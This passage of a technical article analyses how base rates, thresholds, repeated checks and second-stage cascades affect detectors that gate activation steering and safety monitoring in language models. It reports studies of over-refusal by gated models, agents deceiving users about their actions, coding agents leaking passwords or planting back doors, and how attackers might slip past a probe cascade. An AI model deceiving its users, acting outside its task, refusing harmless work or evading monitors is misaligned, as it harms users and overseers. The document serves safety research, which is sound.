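These projections rest on very few cases. The small Qwen model's 2.20 per cent is 11 refusals among 500 harmless prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.9 per cent, which would mean 12,000 to 39,000 wrong refusals. NeuralDaredevil's good result comes from a difference of three prompts. Even the lower end for Qwen gives more than 25 wrong refusals per correct one. If each wrong refusal cancelled out a correct one, this gate would break even only if about 4.7 per cent of prompts were harmful. A developer may reasonably accept many needless refusals to prevent one serious harm, but the published percentages don't show that the gate involves this trade-off.

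### How common target inputs are in real traffic

Few companies publish base rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of sensitive conversation:

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
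| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures concern distress and dependence, not requests for help with a crime. The two columns also show why a base rate needs a unit. The lower rates on the right would apply to a gate that checks each message. If that gate had the invented detector's 90 per cent sensitivity and 3 per cent false-alarm rate, its PPV for suicidal messages would be 1.5 per cent.

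OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement matter a great deal when cases are this rare. The reason is that a company usually has to estimate the base rate with a detector. The share of traffic that a detector flags is

$$q = πs + (1-π)φ$$

The invented detector would flag 3.00 per cent of messages if none were suicidal and 3.04 per cent if 0.05 per cent were. If the developer's false-alarm rate were wrong by even 0.05 percentage points, the error would be larger than that difference. A reliable estimate of how many messages are suicidal therefore requires people or a much better classifier to check a sample.

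Bad outputs are rarer than sensitive inputs, because the model handles many of those inputs well. OpenAI's automated evaluation scored the updated GPT-5 as 91 per cent compliant with the desired behaviour on a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. If the model also failed on 9 per cent of all suicidal messages in ordinary traffic, which is probably too pessimistic, about one message in 22,000 would get a bad reply. The invented gate would then need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent, instead of 3 per cent, to break even with everything else unchanged.

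Improving the model can also make an existing gate harmful. OpenAI estimates that its update cut undesired responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent. A cut of that size would lower the rate of bad outputs in the invented example from 2 per cent to 0.7 per cent, well below the break-even rate.

Different models can have very different base rates on the same tasks. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday jobs in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each job put the model under some pressure, such as a conflicting order from a supposed authority or a tool that failed. A language model then compared what the agent told the user with the record of what it had done. It judged 24.8 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs deceptive, 1.7 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's and none of the 472 Claude Opus 5 runs on which it reached a verdict. The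 pressure probably makes these rates higher than in normal use, but a gate that helps Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily harm Claude Opus 5.

### PPV of published detectors

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that watch coding agents for actions outside their task, such as leaking passwords or installing a back door. Their best monitor, a language model that reads each proposed step, caught 95.4 per cent of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of clean ones. They calculate that its PPV would be 0.60 if 8.1 per cent of runs were rogue. A monitor made of 847 text patterns caught 86 per cent of rogue runs but also flagged 78 per cent of clean ones, so its PPV was 0.089, hardly better than picking runs at random.

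The PPV of 0.60 is uncertain because the false-alarm rate behind it comes from six mistakes in 108 clean runs. The plausible range for that rate puts the PPV between about 0.42 and 0.76. The PPV also depends on the base rate of 8.1 per cent, which is the share of rogue runs that the researchers put in their larger test set, not a measurement from a deployed service. They note that real rogue events are too rare for statistical evaluation. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the same monitor would have a PPV of about 0.15.

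In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that look for made-up citations in scientific papers. GPT-5.1 flagged 83.7 per cent of the false citations and 41.1 per cent of the real ones. If 2 per cent of citations are false, which they consider realistic for a conference, only 4.0 per cent of the citations it flags would be false (its PPV). The best independent tool at that base rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a PPV of about 16 per cent, but only because it flags few citations, and it misses over half of the false ones. The base rate may be even lower than 2 per cent, since one audit they cite found made-up citations in 53 of 4,841 accepted papers (1.1 per cent), and most of the references in those papers were presumably real.

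Neither StepShield nor HALLMARK involves steering, so a false alarm in either one takes up a reviewer's time or interrupts an agent but does not alter a sound reply.

When harmful requests are rare, most flags from probes that detect them are false alarms. The probe in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) catches between 98.4 and 100 per cent of harmful requests on which an agent would call a tool, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If one request in a thousand were of this kind, about 2 per cent of the probe's flags would be correct. A simple classifier that sees only the text did equally well. The activation-based classifier in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) caught 64.7 per cent of harmful requests at its stricter setting and raised false alarms on 3.7 per cent of harmless inputs. At the same base rate, 1.7 per cent of its flags would be correct.

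The false-alarm rate in these calculations is an average over different kinds of harmless text. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a detector that follows activations from layer to layer wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5 per cent of prompts on average across seven harmless test sets. It flagged none of the code or school mathematics prompts, but it flagged between 3 and 6 per cent of those from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions from which Lee and colleagues also drew their harmless prompts. For a service whose users mostly send everyday instructions, the Alpaca rate is a better estimate than the average.

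### AUROC and operating points

A detector with a lower threshold catches more target inputs but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Each point on the curve is an operating point, and a hard gate uses only one. AUROC is the area under the whole curve.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100 per cent. A gate for rare targets can use only the far left of the curve, perhaps the first 1 or 2 per cent, which accounts for very little of the area. A detector that catches nothing until the false-alarm rate reaches 2 per cent, and everything after that, would have an AUROC of 0.98 but be useless to a developer who could tolerate only 1 per cent.

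AgentDecept contains a real case that comes close to this. Zhang and colleagues replayed agents' transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on its activations to recognise falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the execution record contradicts. They tested it on 37 Gemini runs that contained falsification and 295 that did not. The AUROC was 0.979, but sensitivity depended heavily on the threshold:

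| False-alarm rate per neutral turn | Falsification runs caught | Runs with any of three kinds of deception caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The right-hand column comes from a combined detector with an AUROC of 0.943. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the two detectors perform almost equally despite their different AUROCs. With only 37 positive runs, the 56.8 per cent could plausibly be between 41 and 71 per cent. False alarms are counted per turn and catches per run, so these rates can't go directly into the PPV formula. A run averages 16 turns, each of which could trigger a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues did not steer the agents, and they leave probe-guided interventions to future research.

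A detector's operating point can also shift when it has no explicit threshold. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested a language model as a judge of whether documents contained hidden instructions. Depending on the wording of its prompt, the judge caught from 11 per cent of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4 per cent, to 93 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 18.9 per cent. The likelihood ratios at these extremes were about 8 and 5, so at any given base rate the prompt that missed most attacks would have given the higher PPV.

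If a target appears once in a thousand inputs, the false-alarm rate must be at most about 0.1 per cent for half the flags to be right. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector's rate is below 0.1 per cent, a developer would need to test it on about 3,000 harmless prompts and get no false alarms, but the CAST test set had only 500. A detector with a rate of exactly 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 harmless prompts without a mistake ($0.999^{3000} ≈ 0.05$).

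### Thresholds tuned for F1 on balanced data

A short calculation shows what a threshold like CAST's, tuned for F1 on balanced data, does when harmful prompts are rare. If $P$ is the number of target inputs and $N$ the number that the detector flags, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{P + N}$$

Suppose the detector flags one more input, which has probability $p$ of being a target. On average this adds $p$ to the true positives and 1 to $N$, the number of flagged inputs. The F1 score rises if $p$ is greater than $\mathrm{TP}/(P+N)$, where $P$ is the number of targets. This ratio is half the current F1. The best threshold for F1 therefore flags every input whose probability of being a target is more than half the F1 score the detector achieves.

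When half of all prompts are harmful and the search reaches an F1 of 0.9, the lowest-scoring prompt that the detector flags has a 45 per cent chance of being harmful, so flagging it is reasonable. If only one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the odds for a prompt with the same score are 999 times lower, and its chance of being harmful is about 1 in 1,200. The gate still steers the reply to that prompt at full strength.

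The F1 score on balanced data can also favour a detector that does worse when positives are rare. On HALLMARK's main test set, in which 54 per cent of citations were false, GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 0.77 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.63. At a base rate of 2 per cent, GPT-5.1's score would drop to 0.08 and Gemini's to 0.24, which reverses the order. A detector that flags everything scores 0.667 on balanced data, since half its flags are right and it misses nothing. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict unethical actions, one very small model outscored three models built as safety filters. It scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, most likely because it flagged everything.

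Precision, the usual name for PPV in machine learning, is just as misleading on balanced data. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, asked GPT-4.1 to find replies that needlessly refused legitimate questions or moralised about them. When half the replies were like this, its precision was 0.82 and its recall 0.99. Those figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 22 per cent, so precision would fall to about 0.19 if only 5 per cent of replies were like this.

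### Resetting the threshold

When the base rate is known, a developer can correct the probe's scores without retraining it. A logistic probe's offset $b$ reflects the mix of examples in its training data. If the training set was balanced, the corrected offset is

$$b' = b + \ln\frac{π}{1-π}$$

For one target in a thousand, this subtracts 6.9 from $b$. The corrected score then estimates the probability that an input from real traffic is a target. This works only if the original scores were accurate probabilities and only the proportion of targets has changed. CAST's cosine similarity is not a probability, so its developer would first have to convert it into one using labelled examples.

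The gate should then fire when this probability exceeds the break-even value $ρ/(r_p + ρ)$, provided that repairs and breaks matter equally and both rates also hold near the threshold. This rule is stricter than requiring the PPV of all flags to exceed that value, because very reliable flags can raise the average above it even when many other flags fall below. In the invented example the break-even value is 29 per cent. If the detector were a logistic probe trained on equal numbers of good and bad outputs, its uncorrected score would have to exceed 0.951 at a base rate of 2 per cent, 0.975 at 1 per cent and 0.9975 at 0.1 per cent. Small errors in the probe's highest scores would therefore matter a great deal, and few good outputs in an ordinary training set score that high.

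If the base rate is uncertain, the developer can limit the false-alarm rate instead, as Zhang and colleagues did, which requires no estimate of how common targets are. When targets are very rare, the share of ordinary traffic that the detector flags slightly overestimates the false-alarm rate, unless targets make up a large part of the flags. The developer can use the lowest plausible base rate to choose the limit. In the invented example, if bad outputs could be as rare as 0.5 per cent, the gate would need a false-alarm rate below 1.1 per cent to avoid net harm, assuming error recall stayed at 0.9. But recall usually falls as the threshold rises, so the developer has to measure it again at the new threshold and repeat the calculation. There may be no threshold at which the gate helps across the whole plausible range of base rates.

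A drifting base rate is harder to notice, because the share of traffic that the detector flags depends on both the base rate and the false-alarm rate. If this share falls from 4.74 to 3.87 per cent in the invented example, bad outputs may have halved to 1 per cent, or the false-alarm rate may have fallen from 3 to 2.1 per cent. Checking a sample of flagged cases against unsteered replies would show which had happened, since the PPV would fall to 23 per cent in the first case and rise to 47 per cent in the second. The right response would be to raise the threshold in the first case and possibly to lower it in the second.

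False-alarm rates drift in practice. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41.1 to 75.9 per cent on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were too recent for its training data. Claude Opus 4.7's rate on the main test set rose from 7.2 per cent in May 2026 to 15.4 per cent in September, although the researchers were calling the same model by the same name. At a low base rate, doubling the false-alarm rate roughly halves the PPV if the detector catches the same share of targets.

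## Repeated checks during generation and second-stage checks

The false-alarm rates discussed so far describe one decision per output. CAST makes a single decision when it processes the prompt, but a gate that checks every token makes several hundred decisions during one reply, and each can be a false alarm. A second detector that checks only flagged cases can reduce false alarms by cancelling them before any steering takes place.

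### How false alarms accumulate

Let $f$ be the chance that a single check raises a false alarm on a good reply. If the checks are independent, all $T$ of them stay silent with probability $(1-f)^T$, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$φ = 1 - (1 - f)^T$$

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per token gives a 39 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over 500 tokens. Matching the invented gate's false-alarm rate of 3 per cent per output would require a rate of only about 0.006 per cent per token.

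Repeated checks also give the detector more chances to catch a bad reply. If each check had a 1 per cent chance of firing on a bad reply, the gate would fire at least once in 99 per cent of bad replies of that length. But the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 for one check to about 2.5 for the whole reply, and with enough checks the gate would fire on nearly every reply, good or bad.

Readings from nearby tokens are correlated, which lowers the share of replies that contain a false alarm. Neighbouring tokens share almost all their context, so a passage that misleads a probe at one token will probably mislead it at the next. Suppose that false alarms come in runs of ten tokens and still affect 0.1 per cent of tokens. A run then starts about once in 10,000 tokens, and only 4.9 per cent of 500-token replies contain one, although the average is still half a wrongly flagged token per reply.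 A per-token rate therefore doesn't show how many replies a gate disturbs, and developers need to count those replies directly. The strictest setting of Zhang and colleagues' deception probe has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per turn, so between 1 and 16 per cent of neutral 16-turn runs could contain a false alarm.

False positives accumulate in the same way for women who attend breast screening for years. *Risk of breast cancer after false‐positive results in mammographic screening* gives American estimates for ten years of screening from age 50. The chance of at least one false positive is 61 per cent with a mammogram every year and 42 per cent with one every two years. About 16 per cent of first mammograms and 10 per cent of later ones gave a false positive. If the screens were independent, the chance over ten of them would be 66 per cent, slightly higher than the estimate for yearly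 screening. In Europe, the chance over ten two-yearly screens is about 20 per cent, the same as for ten independent screens with a false-positive rate of 2.2 per cent each.

### Averages, maximums and latching

A gate can fire based on the combined scores of many tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show how much the method of combining scores matters. They trained probes on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on short prompts and on very long ones. The long harmless prompts, mostly code, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

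| How the probe combines token scores | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Sum of the highest scores from 20 scoring functions | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

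One harmful request among a million tokens barely changes the mean score, so the mean probe missed nearly every long attack. Using the maximum score avoids this problem, but every additional token is another chance of a high score. The 82.14 per cent in the third row equals the chance of at least one error across 153 independent short prompts, each with a 1.12 per cent error rate. The probes also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the combining rule. Training on long prompts can also reduce misses. Another probe missed 87.88 per cent of long attacks when trained only on short prompts and 1.34 per cent when trained on long ones too, but the added training data meant that training took 22 times the resources.

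Averages work better when the evidence is spread throughout a text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical problems. A probe based on a simple mean did almost as well as their best one, while probes based on a maximum were less consistent. The researchers suggest that judging the stakes often requires the context of the whole conversation.

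Averaging removes only the errors that differ from token to token. The average of 16 independent readings has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single reading. If every pair of readings has a correlation of 0.5, the fraction is almost three-quarters. Averaging therefore smooths out a lone spike, but a harmless passage full of alarming words can still trigger the gate. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found this problem in harmless scientific discussions that mention dangerous substances. They trained a probe on the average of its eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so that one window could not decide the result. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, this raised the share of harmful exchanges caught by 35.55 per cent compared with earlier streaming probes. The gains on shorter, more general conversations were much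 smaller.

Averaging also delays the response. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) uses a moving average that gives each new reading a weight of 0.2, so it covers roughly the last five tokens. If the earlier scores were zero, a single score of 1 raises the average only to 0.2. If the score stays at 1, the average takes four tokens to rise above 0.5, and the model generates those tokens without steering.

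A gate can steer only the tokens it flags, or it can latch, which means that steering stays on from the first flag until the reply ends. A latch makes false alarms much more harmful. If false alarms are independent and occur at 0.1 per cent of tokens, a gate steers an average of half a token in a good 500-token reply without a latch and 107 tokens with one. Either gate would steer at least one token in 39 per cent of such replies, but the break rate is probably much higher with a latch.

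Blocking systems also latch. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built to stop Claude models from helping with weapons of mass destruction, in which one flag blocks the rest of the reply. The training method therefore penalises a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. It also averages scores over 16 tokens so that a single high reading does not end a reply. A steering gate could use a softer latch that switches off after a long run of low scores.

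### Steering changes the next reading

If steering lowers the detector's score, a gate without a latch may stop steering while the model is partway through a harmful answer. The score then rises, the gate turns steering back on, and the reply alternates between steered and unsteered tokens.

Steering can affect later detector readings through both the text and the activations. The model computes each new token from the ones before it, so a changed word changes all the readings that follow. In a standard language model, each layer receives information only from lower layers, at the current token and earlier ones. A probe below the first steered layer therefore reacts only to the changed text, while a probe above it also reads the altered activations. CAST's gate for Hermes 2 Pro is below the steered layers, so even if it ran at every token, it would react only to the text.

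Steering can leave a recognisable trace in higher layers. In *Steering Awareness*, researchers trained a Gemma model to report steering and added vectors for many different concepts at layer 28. The vectors pointed in different directions at that layer, but the resulting changes in the activations became much more alike by layer 41. Their cosine similarity to a shared direction rose from about 0.2 to 0.75. A late probe might respond to this trace instead of the harmful content it should detect.

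A simple model shows when the loop settles down. Suppose the detector would give every token a score of $u$ without steering, and a soft gate sets the dose equal to the current score $s_t$. If each unit of steering lowers the next score by $k$, then

$$s_{t+1} = u - k s_t$$

The score settles at $u/(1+k)$ if $k$ is below 1. If $k$ is above 1, each correction overshoots by more than the last, until the gate swings between strong steering and none. Basing the dose on a moving average in which each new score has weight $β$ raises the stability limit on $k$ from 1 to $2/β - 1$, which is 9 when $β$ is 0.2. Averaging also makes the gate less sensitive to spikes.

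Even a stable gate of this kind leaves part of the problem uncorrected, because it needs a positive score to keep steering. Stronger correction leaves a smaller error but makes oscillation more likely. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes the same trade-off within a single forward pass, where the corrections happen from layer to layer. To address this, it proposes a controller that also accounts for the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

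Developers who use a gate without a latch need to measure its accuracy with the steering running. A full latch removes this need within a single reply, because the detector's readings have no effect after it fires, and all its earlier readings come from unsteered text. Accuracy measured on unsteered replies therefore still applies.

### A second check on flagged cases

Most false alarms in mammography lead only to more tests. According to *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, about 12 per cent of American women who have a digital mammogram every year for ten years get at least one false-positive recommendation for a biopsy. This is far below the 61 per cent who have at least one false alarm, although the two figures come from different groups of women.

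A gate can also confirm its flags before it steers. Let $r_1$ and $φ_1$ be the error recall and false-alarm rate of the original detector. Let $r_2$ be the share of its correct flags that pass the second check, and $φ_2$ the share of its false alarms that do. For the whole gate,

$$r_d = r_1 r_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad φ = φ_1 φ_2$$

A second check lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, so it is useful only if it removes many false alarms and few correct flags. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* gives HIV testing as the best-known example of this design. Programmes begin with a test that misses few infections, then use a more specific one on people who test positive. The second test can be expensive because few people need it.

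At a base rate of 1 per cent, where the invented gate does net harm, it flags 900 bad outputs and 2,970 good ones. Suppose a second check passes 90 per cent of the correct flags and 10 per cent of the false alarms. The gate then steers 810 bad outputs and 297 good ones, repairing 405 and breaking about 59. If the second check makes many of the same mistakes as the detector and passes half of the false alarms, the gate steers 1,485 good outputs and breaks 297 of them.

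| Invented example: base rate of bad outputs | Net gain per 100,000, no second check | Second check passes 10% of false alarms | Second check passes 50% of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +22,200 | +20,220 | +20,100 |
| 10% | +3,960 | +3,996 | +3,780 |
| 2% | +312 | +751 | +516 |
| 1% | −144 | +346 | +108 |
| 0.1% | −554 | −19 | −259 |

The better check does harm when the base rate is above about 11 per cent, because it cancels more repairs than breaks. At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, even this check isn't selective enough to produce a net gain. These figures assume that steering works equally well on the flags that pass, which a developer would need to test.

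As in the error identity, each rate must come from the cases that reach its stage, so $r_2$ and $φ_2$ must come from flagged outputs. Multiplying rates measured on all outputs would assume that the two detectors make independent mistakes. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, corrects for this by adding the covariance between the tests' errors:

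$$φ = φ_1 φ_{\text{all}} + c$$

Here $φ_{\text{all}}$ is the second check's false-alarm rate on all good outputs and $c$ is the covariance. Suppose that rate is 10 per cent in the invented example. If the two checks' errors were independent, the whole gate would have a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent. If the second check also flags half of the first check's false alarms, the rate is 1.5 per cent, five times as high. The correlation between the two detectors' false alarms is then only 0.23, which a developer could dismiss as low.

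Medical data show dependence of this size. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,309 patients with symptoms who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test wrongly flagged 129 of the 1,299 people without cancer, and the second flagged 63 of those 129 again, or 49 per cent. The second test flagged 8.5 per cent of all people without cancer, so independence would have predicted about 11 repeat false alarms. Both tests also missed the same cancer, but the data included only ten cancers, too few to conclude much about sensitivity.

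The same dependence reduces false positives when one positive result is enough to trigger action, as with a gate that checks every token. At least one test was positive for 13.6 per cent of the people without cancer, but the figure would have been about 18 per cent if the errors had been independent. Dependence can also help a second check keep correct flags. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among people who tested positive on the first.

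### Cascades that start with a probe

AI companies already combine probes with second checks, because running a separate language model on everything would take too much compute, while a probe takes little. The systems described here block replies or pass cases to a stronger classifier. None of them steers the model, so they provide evidence about detection but not about repair or break rates.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested a cascade on prompts that asked for help with biological weapons. A probe scored each prompt by the highest value of a moving average over it, and only prompts that scored above a threshold went to a large classifier. This cut the compute used for classification by more than a factor of ten with no significant loss of performance. At some thresholds the cascade did slightly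 better than the large classifier alone. The researchers think this was because the two made different mistakes, so the probe screened out many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged.

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* checks the reply as well as the prompt. A probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout each exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier based on a smaller Claude model. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55 per cent) and the classifier's (45 per cent). In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent of all exchanges for refusal. If the probe alone had controlled steering at the same threshold, it would have steered about 110 times as many exchanges as the full system flagged.

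The 0.05 per cent is a share of all traffic, including any harmful requests, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. The best evidence about missed cases comes from 1,736 hours of attempted attacks, in which testers found one serious weakness but no method that worked on all eight target questions. The probe's scores on attempted attacks agreed less with those of an external text classifier than the scores of two such classifiers did with each other. This suggests that a probe and a text classifier make a better pair than two text classifiers, although the comparison doesn't directly measure how many false alarms each pair shares.

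Google's cascade uses two thresholds, so Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's decision when its score is very low or very high and send the cases in between to a Gemini model. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a similar medical rule called "believe the extreme". With the Gemini model checking about 8 per cent of cases, the cascade had a lower error rate than either detector alone, but the margins of error were wide. A steering gate with this design would still act on false alarms with very high probe scores, because the second model would not check them.

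McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues also send uncertain cases to a larger model, but they define uncertainty by rank, choosing the cases with probe scores closest to the median. For those cases, they average the two detectors' scores. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between high-stakes conversations and the rest. If only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary harmless conversations, and the cascade would send those to the larger model. A developer would have to choose a different range of scores for real traffic.

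Their results also show why a probe may need a second check. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, their best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55 per cent. They conclude that neither is good enough on its own when false alarms directly affect users, as they would in a steering gate. The probe caught far more at false-alarm rates of 20 to 40 per cent, and rates that high can be acceptable if a flag only leads to another check.

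Lowering the probe's threshold doesn't always help, however. Suppose that doing so in the invented example raises error recall from 90 to 97 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 3 to 10 per cent. With the better second check and a base rate of 1 per cent, the net gain falls from 346 to about 239. A developer might still prefer the lower threshold if a missed case were much worse than a spoiled reply.

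Cases that the probe clears never reach the second check, so even a very good second check cannot catch them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that this gives attackers a weak point, since they only have to get the probe to classify a prompt as harmless. The researchers had not tested their cascade against people deliberately trying to evade it.

The second check also takes time. A gate that reads only the prompt can delay the few flagged replies until the check finishes. A gate that fires mid-reply must either pause the model or let it continue and discard the new text if the check confirms the flag. A mid-reply gate could run fewer checks by reserving them for cases where steering is likely to help.

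## What steering does to the outputs it is applied to

The invented example assumed a repair rate of 50 per cent and a break rate of 20 per cent. Researchers can measure both rates by running the same prompts with and without steering. Some steering vectors repair nearly every bad output, some repair none, and several break about as many outputs as they repair.

### Missed hazards in patient messages

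In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could make a language model act on medical hazards that it had overlooked. Doctors labelled 400 patient messages and found a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, in 144 of them. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, recommended urgent action for 65 of these and missed the other 79. Yet a linear probe on the model's activations separated hazardous messages from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.982.

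The researchers tried four ways of turning this internal signal into better replies:

- Concept steering used another model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts. The researchers overrode the values of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard.
- Feature steering used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features. The researchers fixed the 20 features most strongly linked to hazards at the levels typical of detected hazards.
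- Activation patching added a vector at layer 22. This vector was the difference between the average activations for detected hazards and for missed ones.
- The truthfulness separator vector (TSV) was the same kind of difference, taken at layer 23.

| Intervention | Missed hazards repaired | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
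| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Feature steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| TSV, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| TSV, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 (9%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
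| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 (4%) | 9 of 65 (14%) |

The strongest TSV did best but left 76 per cent of the missed hazards uncorrected. With so few cases, its repair rate could plausibly be from 16 to 35 per cent and its break rate from 2 to 15 per cent. At strength 1, repairs and breaks cancelled out.

Concept steering worked best when the researchers switched off the hazard concepts, even though this should have made hazards harder for the model to notice. Switching off random concepts worked about as well, which suggests that the changes came from disturbing the model in general. Feature steering changed no outputs. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change, but the result would be the same if the intervention had never taken effect, and they report no test on a behaviour known to respond to steering.

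Activation patching and the TSV are almost the same method at neighbouring layers, and their net gains at strength 5 are similar, at 11 and 10 cases. The effect at high strength is therefore probably real, but it may be smaller than it looks because the researchers built and tested both vectors on the same 144 hazards. They also sampled tokens at random for the baseline, but always picked the most probable token when steering with these two methods. If they counted changes against that baseline, some would have occurred without steering, which may be why the counts at strength 1 are so evenly matched.

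### The 53-point gap

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes and what it does, which they calculate by subtracting the model's sensitivity (45.1 per cent) from the probe's AUROC (98.2 per cent). These are different quantities, since AUROC covers all thresholds and sensitivity covers only one.

Their data allow a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96.25 per cent of the 400 messages correctly, so it made 15 mistakes. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, its sensitivity would be 90 per cent, at least 44 points above the model's 45.1 per cent. But the model's figure is too low, because the program that scored its replies searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to contact the patient's provider. A refined version of the program raised the figure to 72.9 per cent, which leaves a gap of between 17 and 27 points. Part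 of the remaining gap may arise because doctors invented most of the hazardous messages, while most of the benign ones were real.

The scoring problem also affects the repair rate. Basu and colleagues argue that it applies equally to steered and unsteered replies and so does not bias their estimates. However, if the refined program is right, the unsteered replies to about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards already recommended action, and a "repair" of one of those could be only a change of wording. The steering vectors were derived from the same labels, so they may partly encode that difference in wording.

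The researchers never used the probe as a gate, and they do not report what steering did to the 256 benign messages. Any false alarm would lead a gate to steer a benign message, and a vector that pushes the model toward seeing hazards could make it send healthy people to hospital. As a rough calculation, suppose a gate steers every message that the probe classifies as hazardous, at strength 10, and that 6 per cent of messages contain a hazard, as among the real messages in the test. Out of 1,000 messages, 60 would be hazardous. Without steering, the model would miss about 33 of these. Steering would correct 8 of those misses but turn 2 correct detections into misses, a net gain of 6. If all 15 of the probe's mistakes were false alarms, the gate would also steer about 55 benign messages, and making more than 6 of those replies wrong would outweigh the gain.

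### Controls with random directions

A steering vector may repair outputs only because any disturbance changes some of them. If a model misses half of all hazards, a random push will turn some misses into detections and some detections into misses. Researchers can check for this by steering with a random direction of the same size. At strength 1, Basu and colleagues' random direction both repaired and broke slightly more cases than the TSV. At strength 5, the random direction made the model worse by 6 cases, while the TSV made it better by 10, so the TSV seems to contain useful information that has an effect only when the push is strong. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10.

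*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares learned vectors with three controls. Across 109 settings, the learned vectors had an average gain of 0.124 in the intended direction. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect, and neither did vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels. The strictest control used directions that disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the learned vectors did. These also had almost no effect on the target behaviour, so general disruption cannot explain the gain. Similarly, *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, reports little or no effect on refusal in five of six models when the plane is random.

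A random push can also change the output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a strong random push lowered the frequency of the targeted kind of story event by 7 to 8 percentage points. Compared with that push, the learned direction still changed the frequency by 18 to 34 points, as intended. Without the control, a reader would have attributed to the learned direction a change that any strong push might cause. The control is limited because it used only one random direction, and another could behave differently.

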